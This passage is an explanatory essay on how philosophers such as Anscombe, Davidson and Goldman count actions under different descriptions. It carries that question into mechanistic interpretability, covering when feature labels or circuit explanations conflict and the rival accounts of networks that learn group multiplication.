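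Anscombe says that the man is performing one action with four descriptions. Because his hand is on the handle of a working pump, moving his arm is pumping, and he doesn't have to do anything else to pump. Because the pipe leads to the house, pumping is refilling the supply, and because the water is poisoned, refilling the supply is poisoning the people who drink it. Each description of this one movement depends on more of the circumstances than the one before.

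For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a question beginning with "why", but it gives a cause, not a reason. "For no particular reason" is a good answer, so someone who taps a rhythm on the pump handle for no reason is still tapping it intentionally. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully say "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the spasm people sometimes have as they fall asleep.

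A person can know what he is doing under one description but not another, so the same action can be intentional under the first and unintentional under the second. A man who refills a water supply without knowing that the water is poisoned is refilling it intentionally, but he is not intentionally poisoning anyone.

Knowing about the poison isn't enough to make the poisoning intentional either. Anscombe imagines that the man does know, but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping." This doesn't answer her question in the sense she means, because it gives no reason for poisoning anyone. We might doubt him if, for example, he normally pumped for an hour but this time went on all night. But if he is telling the truth, he knowingly poisons the people without intending to.

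| Description | He is part of the plot | He knows, but is only doing his job | He knows nothing of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving his arm | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Pumping water | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Refilling the supply | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Poisoning the people | Intentional | Not intentional | Not intentional |

A man who is only doing his job may still be guilty of a terrible wrong. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* points out that to hold people responsible for an act under a given description, we need to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true of it.

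Asking "Why?" also puts the four descriptions in order. If we ask the plotter why he is moving his arm, he can say he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can say he is refilling the supply, and if we ask why he is doing that, he can say he is poisoning the people in the house. Each answer redescribes the same action and gives the intention behind the action as previously described. Anscombe labels the descriptions A to D, and D, poisoning the people, is the intention with which he does A, B and C.

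Many other true descriptions have no place in this order. The man is also contracting certain muscles, but he wouldn't normally mention them if we asked him why he was pumping. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that later answers may concern the future, and then they give only the aim with which he acts. "To get better people into power" is one such answer, because they haven't taken power yet.

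Anscombe's order concerns how the descriptions are related as reasons. The man doesn't have to go through these steps in his head, and he might never have thought about the order until someone asked. Anscombe also doesn't think that an intentional action contains an extra ingredient, such as an inner act of will, that an unintentional one lacks.

### What "under a description" means

Other philosophers adopted Anscombe's phrase "under a description", and some misunderstood it. She replied in a 1979 essay, "Under a Description", which she included in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind* (Anscombe, 1981). In one of her examples, someone puts a book down on a table without noticing a puddle of ink there. The action is intentional under the description "putting the book down on the table" and unintentional under the description "putting the book down on a puddle of ink".

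Anscombe says that "under the description" belongs with the word "intentional", not with the word "action". She is replying to readers who thought there must be two objects, the action-under-one-description and the action-under-the-other. There is only one action, just as someone who earns one salary as a professor and another as a judge is still one person.

Others thought that she was breaking Leibniz's law, which says that if $x$ and $y$ are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other:

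$$x = y \;\Rightarrow\; (Fx \Leftrightarrow Fy).$$

A single action can be intentional relative to one description and not intentional relative to another. Anscombe compares this to Socrates being taller than Theaetetus but not taller than Plato, which is consistent because the two facts concern his height relative to different people.

Anscombe also objects to saying that an action *happens* under a description. If the person put the book on the ink, that happened, however we describe it. But someone can know about an action, want it or be able to explain it under one description and not under another. She says any one of the descriptions will do as an answer to the question of what action they all describe.

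An act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another even if the one who acts has no language. Suppose a bird lands on a twig to reach some seed, and the twig is smeared with birdlime to trap it. The bird meant to land on the twig but did not mean to land on birdlime, so the same landing is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

An intention can also be less definite than the action that carries it out. Someone who means to put a book on a table may not mean to put it on any particular part of the table, although it has to end up somewhere. The description a person intends their action to fit may also turn out to be false, as when someone makes a slip of the pen and so performs an action other than the one they intended.

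When we call something "intentional under a description", we need to say which event we mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Donald Davidson in which a man intentionally causes himself to trip. The description "he caused himself to trip" is true only if he did something and a stumble resulted. What he did was intentional, but the stumble presumably wasn't intentional under any description.

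### Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler

Davidson, the American philosopher who later invented Swampman, made the idea that one action can be described in many ways central to his work. In his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He writes that he "need not have done four things, but only one", which he has described in four ways.

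His reason for flipping the switch was that he wanted to turn on the light. If a reason explained an action whatever we called it, then, since flipping the switch was alerting the prowler, he would also have alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light. That is plainly wrong. Davidson therefore ties each reason to a description. A person's reason for an action under a description $d$ has two parts:

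- a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, towards actions with a certain property
- a belief that this action, under the description $d$, has that property.

The person who wants to turn on the light believes that flipping the switch will do it. He has no belief about alerting a prowler, so he has no reason of this kind for his act when it is described that way. His desire is also general, since many different movements, at slightly different moments, would have satisfied it, but the flip he made took place at one moment and in one way.

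Davidson's main aim in the essay was to show that reasons are causes. Many philosophers at the time denied this because they thought that giving a reason only redescribes an action. For example, when we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we see the movement as a signal. Davidson agrees that this is a redescription but argues that redescription alone leaves out why the person acted. Suppose a man wants to save Charles from pain, also wants him out of the way, and poisons him. Both reasons fit the action, but perhaps he acted on only one of them. Davidson thinks the best way to make sense of this difference is that the reason he acted on caused the action and the other did not.

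Davidson's opponents replied that a cause must be separate from its effect, whereas redescribing an event only gives the same event a second name. Davidson answered that we often describe events by their causes. When we call an injury a burn, we describe it by its cause, but the injury and the heat are still separate events. Similarly, we can describe a movement as "what he did because he wanted light" without treating the desire and the movement as the same thing.

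### Events as things we can describe again

All of this assumes that an action is something we can refer to and describe again, as we can with a person. In 1963 Davidson had no clear account of how ordinary sentences do this. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" names two people, but no phrase in it names an event. He later proposed that the sentence says, in effect, that there was an event of a certain kind. Alvin Goldman, in *Action and Crime*, uses a longer sentence to explain the proposal. "Brutus stabbed Caesar in the back with a knife" becomes

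$$\exists e\,\big[\text{Stabbing}(e) \wedge \text{Agent}(e, \text{Brutus}) \wedge \text{Object}(e, \text{Caesar}) \wedge \text{InBack}(e) \wedge \text{WithKnife}(e)\big].$$

There was an event $e$ such that $e$ was a stabbing, Brutus did it, Caesar suffered it, it was in the back, and it was with a knife.

Davidson's analysis explains why, if Brutus stabbed Caesar in the back with a knife, it follows that he stabbed Caesar with a knife, and that he stabbed Caesar. On this analysis, the first claim lists descriptions of one event, and we reach the other two just by dropping items from the list. If there were no event for all the items to describe, we would need another explanation of why the inference always works.

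Davidson therefore treats events as particulars, individual things that happen once, at a certain time and place. The event $e$ can satisfy descriptions that are not in the sentence. If it also caused Caesar's death, it was a killing too, and Brutus did not have to do anything more to make it one. Anscombe quotes a similar remark by Davidson that the executioner of Charles I, having cut off the king's head, did not then have to kill him and execute him as well.

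### Causing and explaining

If events are particulars, whether one caused another doesn't depend on how we describe them. Davidson imagines a hurricane that causes a catastrophe. The *Times* reports the hurricane on page 5, and a day later the *Tribune* reports the catastrophe on page 13. The event the *Times* reported on page 5 therefore caused the event the *Tribune* reported on page 13, but describing them this way doesn't explain why the catastrophe happened.

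On this view, causation holds between two events however we describe them, but explanation depends on the descriptions. For example, if $A$ caused $B$, we can describe $A$ as "the cause of $B$". The sentence "the cause of $B$ caused $B$" is then true but useless as an explanation.

Suppose the mayor is also a pickpocket, though his neighbour Oscar doesn't know it. If the mayor broke a window, the pickpocket broke it, because it makes no difference what we call him. But Oscar may believe that the mayor is an upstanding citizen without believing that the pickpocket is. Logicians call contexts like "broke" extensional and contexts like "believes" non-extensional. Davidson holds that "caused" is like "broke", and that "explains" is more like "believes". Goldman disagrees with Davidson about how to count actions, but he accepts that "caused" is extensional, at least between phrases that really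 name events, and reports that most philosophers do too.

Davidson uses the distinction to answer another objection to treating reasons as causes. The objection is that causes and effects fall under general laws, as Hume held, but there is no law that everyone who wants light flips a switch. Davidson points out that there is no law about hurricanes and catastrophes either. A law precise enough to predict the damage would use quite different concepts. So a claim that one event caused another requires only that *some* law covers the two events under *some* description. We can know that a rock broke a window by seeing it happen, even if we can't state a law about which blows break which windows.

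### One event with a mental and a physical description

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson used the same idea to argue that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself physical. Take a driver who notices that his turn is coming up and raises his arm to signal. The argument goes as follows:

1. The noticing, which is a mental event, caused the arm to rise, which is a physical event.
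2. If one event caused another, there is a strict law that covers the two events under some description.
3. No strict law covers events described in mental terms, such as noticing, wanting or believing.
4. The law that covers the noticing must therefore cover it under a physical description.
5. An event with a physical description is a physical event, so the noticing is one.

Davidson called this view anomalous monism. It is a monism because the mental event and the physical event are the same event. It is anomalous, in the old sense of "without laws", because no strict laws apply to the event under its mental description.

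The third step is the most controversial. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson denies that strict laws connect mental states to each other or to physical states. He does so partly because we work out what people believe and want by trying to see them as largely rational, and physics uses no such standard. He had already argued in 1963 that a single desire is a poor basis for predicting what someone will do, because people weigh many considerations against each other. When we say afterwards that a woman left the party because she was bored, we pick out one of several considerations that were competing at the time.

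The argument doesn't imply that each kind of mental event corresponds to a kind of physical event. The driver may notice a turn today and another tomorrow, and the two mental events may have quite different physical descriptions. Each is identical with some physical event, but nobody could translate "noticing a turn" into the language of physics.

If the law that covers the event mentions only its physical properties, the fact that it was a noticing may seem irrelevant to what it caused. Davidson can reply that causation holds between the events themselves, and that the mental description is what explains the arm's movement as a signal. A physicist might predict the arm's exact path and still be unable to say what the driver was doing. This reply is right about explanation, but it is less satisfying on the question of whether the event would have caused the same movement if it had been physically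 the same but not a noticing.

### A different act for each property

Goldman and Jaegwon Kim reject the whole picture of one act with many descriptions. Goldman set out his view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) and restated it in the 1994 article. For both philosophers, an event is an object's having a property at a time. If we write such an event as $[x, P, t]$, where $x$ is the object, $P$ the property and $t$ the time, then

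$$[x, P, t] = [y, Q, t'] \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x = y,\; P = Q \;\text{and}\; t = t'.$$

Flipping a switch and alerting a prowler are different properties, because many people do one without the other. The person in Davidson's example therefore performed at least four acts, one for each property.

Goldman makes this less strange by comparing acts to other instances of properties. The whiteness of a particular sheet of paper would cease to exist if someone burned the sheet, so it differs from whiteness in general. It also differs from the sheet's squareness. He holds that each of these is an instance of exactly one property. A sheet's redness is an instance of redness but not of being coloured. Likewise, John's saying "hello" and his saying "hello" loudly are two different acts.

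On Kim's version of the view, events differ only if they differ in object, property or time, so different phrases can describe the same act. Suppose John's wife, Mary, is also Trudy's mother. John's kissing his wife and John's kissing Trudy's mother are then one event, because they involve the same two people and the same property.

Critics such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore complain that even this gives far too many acts. If John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, Mary gets one kiss, not one kiss plus a tender kiss plus a kiss on the cheek. Goldman agrees that there was only one kissing. He counts the kissing-tenderly and the kissing-on-the-cheek as separate acts, but not as further kissings, because each is an instance of a different property. Moore jokes that this makes even lazy people very busy, and Goldman replies that how busy people are depends on their effort, not on the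 number of their acts.

Goldman also uses the word "by" to explain how all these acts belong together. Suppose Ned plays the piano by moving his hands. He puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another, both by playing the piano. Goldman draws the acts as a tree with the hand movements at the root, the playing above them, and two branches at the top, one for each listener. Ned does not wake Molly by putting Dolly to sleep, so no line connects the two branches directly. Anscombe's four descriptions would form a single column with the arm movement at the bottom.

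### Did the killing cause the gun to go off?

Goldman's arguments for counting acts this way all rely on Leibniz's law. If flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same act, everything true of one would be true of the other. He therefore looks for something true of only one.

In the best-known example, John pulls a trigger, the gun goes off, and the bullet kills Jim. *Act individuation and basic acts* sets out the argument that the pulling and the killing must be two acts, because the pulling caused the gun to go off and the killing did not.

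Anscombe replies that "John's killing of Jim caused the gun to go off" is true but sounds strange because it describes the act by Jim's death, which had not yet happened when the gun went off. "He married his widow" sounds strange for a similar reason, since she wasn't his widow at the wedding, but it can be true of any man whose wife outlives him. Anscombe suggests removing the strangeness by spelling out "John's killing of Jim" as "that act which (as things turned out) was the killing of Jim".

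Moore similarly accepts that the sentence is true, and attributes its oddness to the way it repeats information. Goldman objects that repetition can't explain the case of Ned's piano playing, because "Ned's putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake up" sounds false but repeats nothing. He thinks the simplest explanation is that it is false. But he also says the sentence wrongly suggests that Dolly's falling asleep had something to do with Molly's waking. A true sentence can suggest something false, so this could explain the oddness even if Ned performed only one act. "What Ned did to put Dolly to sleep also woke Molly" doesn't suggest this connection, and it sounds true.

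Goldman's argument from causes is better. John, tense after a quarrel with his wife, answers the phone and says "hello" very loudly without meaning to. His tension was a cause of his saying "hello" loudly, but it doesn't seem to have been a cause of his saying "hello", because he would have said it anyway. Goldman quotes a similar case from Fred Dretske, in which a driver's tug on the wheel makes the car move in a certain direction, but the driver's heavy foot, not the tug, makes it move at 63 miles an hour.

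Someone who thinks there was only one act of saying "hello" can say that the tension explains why it was loud but not why it happened. Goldman answers that the tension must then have caused the loudness of that "hello", and that this loudness is an instance of a property, just like the acts in his own theory. This is a fair point about what exists, but it doesn't show that the loudness is an act. We could accept both a single act of speaking and a separate instance of loudness, as we accept both a sheet of paper and its whiteness.

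### "By" and "with"

Another of Goldman's arguments relies on the word "by". Jasper moved his hand, thereby moved his queen, thereby checkmated his opponent, and thereby gave the opponent a heart attack. So he checkmated his opponent by moving his queen. If these were the same act, as the philosophers Goldman is arguing against claim, he would also have moved his queen by checkmating his opponent, which is absurd.

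Anscombe thinks this argument would also prove that the President of the United States and the Commander-in-Chief are two people. The President is Commander-in-Chief by being President, and isn't President by being Commander-in-Chief, but one person is both. Norvin Richards made a similar reply about Gerald Ford, who was the most powerful American by virtue of being President and not the other way round. Goldman responds that he was never trying to show that the chess player was two people. He says that Ford's *being President* and Ford's *being the most powerful American* are two different states of affairs, and that acts are like those states.

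This response assumes what the argument was meant to prove, because the two sides disagree about whether acts are more like states of affairs or more like people. "By" also may not relate two acts. Terence Parsons noticed that we say "John alerted the burglar by turning on the floodlight" and not "by his turning on the floodlight", so perhaps the phrase after "by" doesn't name an act. Parsons still suspected that "by" does relate acts, and Goldman agrees with him.

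The argument from phrases like "with a knife", which also comes from Parsons, is harder to answer. Suppose John flips a switch, which turns on a floodlight and alerts a burglar. He alerted the burglar with the floodlight, but he did not flip the switch with the floodlight. If there was only one event, Davidson's analysis gives

$$\exists e\,\big[\text{Flipping}(e) \wedge \text{Alerting}(e) \wedge \text{WithFloodlight}(e)\big].$$

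We can then drop the middle item and conclude that John flipped the switch with the floodlight, which is false. Goldman adds the case of a spy who secretly signals who he is by openly saying that he has come to pick up the garbage.

Anscombe noticed the same difficulty but drew a different conclusion. In her example, a man buys something with cash from a judge's brother, and the purchase is a bribe to the judge. He made the purchase with cash, but he didn't bribe the judge with cash. She concludes that "with cash" is too closely tied to the verb "purchase" to be treated as a separate fact about the event, and that only phrases for time and place can safely be separated in Davidson's way.

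So the evidence counts against Davidson's analysis of adverbs more than against the claim that the man did one thing. But the analysis neatly explains why stabbing someone with a knife implies stabbing him. Someone who follows Anscombe and gives up the analysis needs a new explanation of that inference.

### When does a killing happen?

Anscombe asked in 1957 when the man at the pump poisons the people in the house, since they fall ill long after he stops pumping. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson used this kind of question to argue against the one-act view. Sirhan Sirhan shot Robert Kennedy, who died the next day. Until Kennedy died, it was true that Sirhan had shot him but not yet true that Sirhan had killed him. Thomson argued that the shooting therefore could not be the killing, because it was over before the killing had happened.

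Anscombe compares the killing to a grandfather. A man isn't a grandfather until his first grandchild is born, but he is the same man before and after the birth, which only makes a new description true of him. Likewise, the shooting was over within seconds, and the description "killing" became true of it the next day. Anscombe would say that in the interval, the act that would prove to be a killing had already occurred.

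Thomson also objects that on this view Kennedy died after Sirhan killed him, and therefore died after he was killed, which is absurd. Anscombe accepts that Kennedy died after the act that turned out to be a killing. But she denies that we can switch to the passive and say he died after he "was killed", because nobody counts as "killed" until he is dead. Switching to the passive sometimes changes a sentence's meaning. For example, "few boys like few girls" doesn't mean the same as "few girls are liked by few boys".

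Most philosophers who count the shooting and the killing as separate acts say that a killing lasts from the killer's movement until the victim's death. This view also has an odd consequence, which Goldman credits to Davidson and Moore. If a queen poisons her victim and dies before he does, she is still killing him after her own death. Thomson eventually said that the question of exactly when the killing happened has no true answer. Anscombe takes this as a sign that no such extra act exists.

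In 1985 Davidson withdrew his first answer to the question of when Odysseus slew Antinous and gave a different one. Goldman has some sympathy with the view that a killing is over once the killer has finished moving, and points out that someone who counts acts as Goldman does can accept it. Neither side therefore has a decisive argument from the timing puzzle.

### Ways of dividing the question

Davidson once proposed that events are the same if they have the same causes and effects. He later agreed with the philosopher W. V. Quine that this test is circular, because we have to know which events are the same before we can count an event's causes and effects. Anscombe adds that the test couldn't settle the dispute anyway, because Davidson would say that John's speaking and his speaking loudly have all the same causes, and Goldman would deny it.

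She doesn't think we need a general test. Nobody needs a theory of personal identity to know that the author of *David Copperfield* is the author of *Bleak House*, and any theory that implied they were two people would be wrong. We can count kisses, deaths and explosions even though "How many actions did you perform this morning?" has no answer, just as we can count the chairs in a room even though "How many things are in this room?" has no answer.

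Others have looked for a position in between. *Actions and Events* treats reddening and reddening slowly as the same event, but counts pulling a trigger and killing someone as two acts because the first produces the second through a chain of causes. In *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, Pietroski (1998) counts a single action when Booth pulls the trigger and shoots Lincoln, but takes "shooting" to apply to a larger event that includes the action and some of its effects. Jennifer Hornsby distinguishes a person's action from the things the person does, so when Mary flips a switch and turns on a light, she does two things in one action.

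Hornsby's distinction shows how much of the dispute is about what to call an "act". Davidson and Anscombe are right that there was one act if acts are individual happenings. Goldman's count is closer to the number of things the person did, in the sense in which two people can do the same thing, and there were several of those. Some disagreement remains, since Goldman thinks that causes and effects attach to his finely divided acts. But both sides can agree about everything that happened in the room, including how many fingers moved and how many prowlers ran away.

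Davidson and Goldman can also agree about what explains what. Davidson thinks the wish to turn on the light explains the act under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the prowler". Goldman counts these as two acts, and the wish explains only the first. On either count, it is true that the person alerted the prowler, but that doesn't explain why the switch moved. Similarly, if two men take turns at Anscombe's pump, one a plotter and the other an employee who has never heard of the poison, "He is poisoning the people in the house" is true of both but explains only why the plotter is pumping.

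## Deciding whether two descriptions of a feature conflict

Two researchers who label a feature differently may disagree about how the network works. Or both may be right, like two people who say that a man is pumping water and that he is refilling a cistern. The following procedure can usually tell these cases apart:

1. Look for an input on which the labels predict different activity, or an intervention for which they predict different effects. If you find one, the labels are rivals, and the result counts against at least one of them.
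2. If the labels never differ in this way, ask whether they imply different steps inside the network. If they do, intervene on those steps.
3. If the labels differ only in their level of detail or in what they are meant to explain, accept both.

### An example of each outcome

Suppose a feature is most active on French newspaper articles about France. One researcher labels it "France" and another "text in French". To distinguish the labels, they could test the feature on an English article about the French parliament and a French article about Canadian ice hockey. If the feature is active only on the English article, "text in French" is wrong. "France" still fits, but so does "European politics". Researchers distinguished the labels "black" and "mine" in Othello-GPT in much the same way.

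Steering with this feature might still make the model switch to French. The feature would then need one label for what activates it and another for its effects.

Now suppose a feature is active when a text mentions exactly one of two people, Ann and Bob. "At least one of them, but not both" and "Ann only, or Bob only" are true of exactly the same texts, so no text can decide between them. But they suggest different intermediate steps:

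| The text mentions | At least one | Both | Ann only | Bob only | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann and Bob | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network subtracts "both" from "at least one", deleting its signal for "both" should turn the feature on for texts that mention both Ann and Bob. If it adds "Ann only" to "Bob only", deleting the "Ann only" signal should turn the feature off for texts that mention only Ann and leave it on for texts that mention only Bob.

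Labels that differ only in level can all be correct. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this distinction to neural networks. For example, the same feature might be labelled by its goal ("the number of closing brackets still due"), its algorithm ("opening brackets minus closing brackets so far") or the neurons that carry it out ("the combined output of neurons 14 and 92"). After "(a (b) c", the subtraction gives 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the one closing bracket still due.

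In the text "a) b (", the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is 0, but one closing bracket is still due. If the feature's activity follows the subtraction, it will be wrong about this text as a count of brackets due. If the label "closing brackets still due" describes what the feature is supposed to track, the feature has made a mistake. If a researcher meant the label as a prediction of the feature's activity, the label is wrong, and it always conflicted with the subtraction label.

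### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Looking inside a network doesn't always settle the matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the rule in the Ann and Bob example, and searched for every explanation that met the usual criteria. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they were meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but used different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

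They first tried every possible circuit, deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that matched the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this demanding causal test didn't show which algorithm the network used.

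As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

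These counts overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count separately, and a reading only has to fit the neurons' activity on ordinary inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a better test, which treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

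To test the idea, they built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used different algorithms, four of which sorted the list and two of which looked for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each network and measured how hard it was to tell two algorithms apart using the variants' activations, on a scale where 1 means the algorithms look the same. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one that looked for duplicates. The difference between algorithms may therefore be a matter of degree.

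### When different circuits do the same thing

Networks often have several parts that could do a job alone, which helps explain why so many circuits pass the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input is 0 or 1, parts A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. If we delete just one part, the output is still always right, so the explanations "A does it" and "B does it" pass the test equally well. They are also equally simple. But when the input is 0, setting either part to 1 changes the output to 1. Only the explanation that includes both parts predicts the result for A and the result for B.

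*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, because there are so many possible circuits that some very different ones add up to nearly the same output. For example, if four connections add 1, 2, 3 and 4 points to the right answer, and the model needs 5 points to choose that answer, then the connections worth 1 and 4 form one circuit that works, and those worth 2 and 3 form another.

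Circuits that look different may be pieces of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits differed depending on whether the sequence used common or rare tokens, but most of the connections specific to each circuit also helped with the other tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with equally common tokens found different circuits.

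Their method can detect separate mechanisms where they exist, as it did in small networks that had learned to follow a different rule after each of two cues.

For other tasks, the differences between circuits seem to be real. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits for different versions of the same task and tested each on the other's inputs. Both circuits worked on each other's inputs in only 43 of 136 pairs. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) weren't interchangeable either. A researcher who finds two circuits for one behaviour should therefore test each on the inputs used to find the other before concluding that they conflict.

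### Twelve neurons in a language model

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, extended the question to pretrained language models. The company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to change an answer this way, and whether removing other neurons would work equally well. The study used different neurons and four smaller models.

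Some questions took two steps to answer, such as which city is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone, such as which country the tower is in. Across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (in this example, "France") to the final one ("Paris") on 28 of 32 questions. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

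Yavuz then tested all $2^{12}$ = 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference. This was more common when the model was initially less confident in its answer (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. If two researchers each found one of these subsets and labelled it "France", they could both have found something real.

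The label "France" still needs more support. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85–92% of the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

Another experiment shows how a label can pass the usual tests and still be wrong. Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. A researcher who tried this only on a question about France might label the group "Paris is the capital of France". But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every country, so the neurons seem to help with answering capital questions in general. Swapping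 activations between questions therefore distinguished two labels that zeroing the neurons could not.

### Two explanations of how networks combine rearrangements

Researchers have also disagreed about a network small enough to examine completely. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same result as some single rearrangement. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output that single one. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Any two of its operations combine into a single one, one operation changes nothing, and each can be undone by an operation in the group.

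In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained such networks with representation theory, which assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each operation in a group. Multiplying two matrices then corresponds to combining their operations. Mathematicians call this assignment a "representation" of the group, which is a different sense of the word from a network representing a concept.

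Adding hours on a clock is a simpler group. Adding one hour turns the hand by 30°, and a 2 × 2 matrix can describe any such turn. To add 9 and 5 in this way, a network would multiply the matrices for 9 and 5, and then score each possible answer $c$ by

$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times (9 + 5 - c)\big).$$

For $c$ = 2, the angle is 360° and the score is 2, the highest possible. For $c$ = 3, the angle is 330° and the score is 1.73. The same steps work for five cards, using larger matrices. The network multiplies the matrices for the two rearrangements, and the best answer is the rearrangement that, when reversed, returns the cards to their starting order.

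Chughtai and colleagues found that two kinds of matrix accounted for about 85% of the variation in one network's output scores. Deleting the part of the activations that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices made the network perform worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They concluded that each neuron checks a simple fact about the result, such as whether card 1 ends up in place 5. This is true of 24 of the 120 rearrangements, a set called a coset.

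A neuron can check whether card 1 ends up in place 5 without working out the whole combined rearrangement. Card 1 ends up there if the first rearrangement moves it to some place and the second moves the card in that place to place 5. Suppose the neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first rearrangement puts card 1 and subtracts the value of the place from which the second fills place 5. If both are place 2, the difference is 2 − 2 = 0, so card 1 ends up in place 5. If they are places 2 and 4, the difference is 2 − (−2) = 4, so it doesn't. With 25 such checks, one for each pairing of a card with a place, the network can identify the combined rearrangement.

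Both methods give the right answer for every pair of rearrangements, so the dispute concerns the steps in between. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits cosets, and they found a test that favours cosets. The network's neurons turn negative results into 0, so a check that gives −4 looks the same as one that gives 0. If the neurons are checking for 0, the network should do better when they output 4 instead of 0 for a result of −4. When the researchers made this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect.

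Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both descriptions are largely right about single neurons. The matrices rearrange a small set of points, and a coset consists of the rearrangements that move a particular point to a particular position. A neuron can therefore depend on one kind of matrix and one family of cosets at once. But neither covers exactly how the neurons work together, and the two descriptions were competing and incomplete explanations of the whole network.

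To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy each one could guarantee. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and that lead can differ by at most 3 points in the real network, the real network must also be right. If the lead could differ by 6, there is no guarantee. An explanation does well on this test if it guarantees high accuracy with less computation than trying all 14,400 pairs.

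Across 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average, in about a third of the time it takes to try every pair. The guarantee was nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the other half, many of which had a different internal structure from the one the explanation describes. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against one, because the researchers may have been too pessimistic when they turned the explanation into a proof.

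They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Those interventions were therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than they had seemed.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training leads each neuron to depend on essentially one basic kind of matrix in a similar network, whose neurons square their inputs. This supports the matrix explanation's description of single neurons, but it doesn't show that the original kind of network multiplies matrices.

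A similar dispute about networks trained on clock arithmetic ended with a more abstract description. Researchers had found two methods, which they called the "clock" and the "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. "Clock" and "pizza" can still conflict as descriptions of one network's details, even though the more abstract description is true of both methods.

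### Does a feature always have one correct label?

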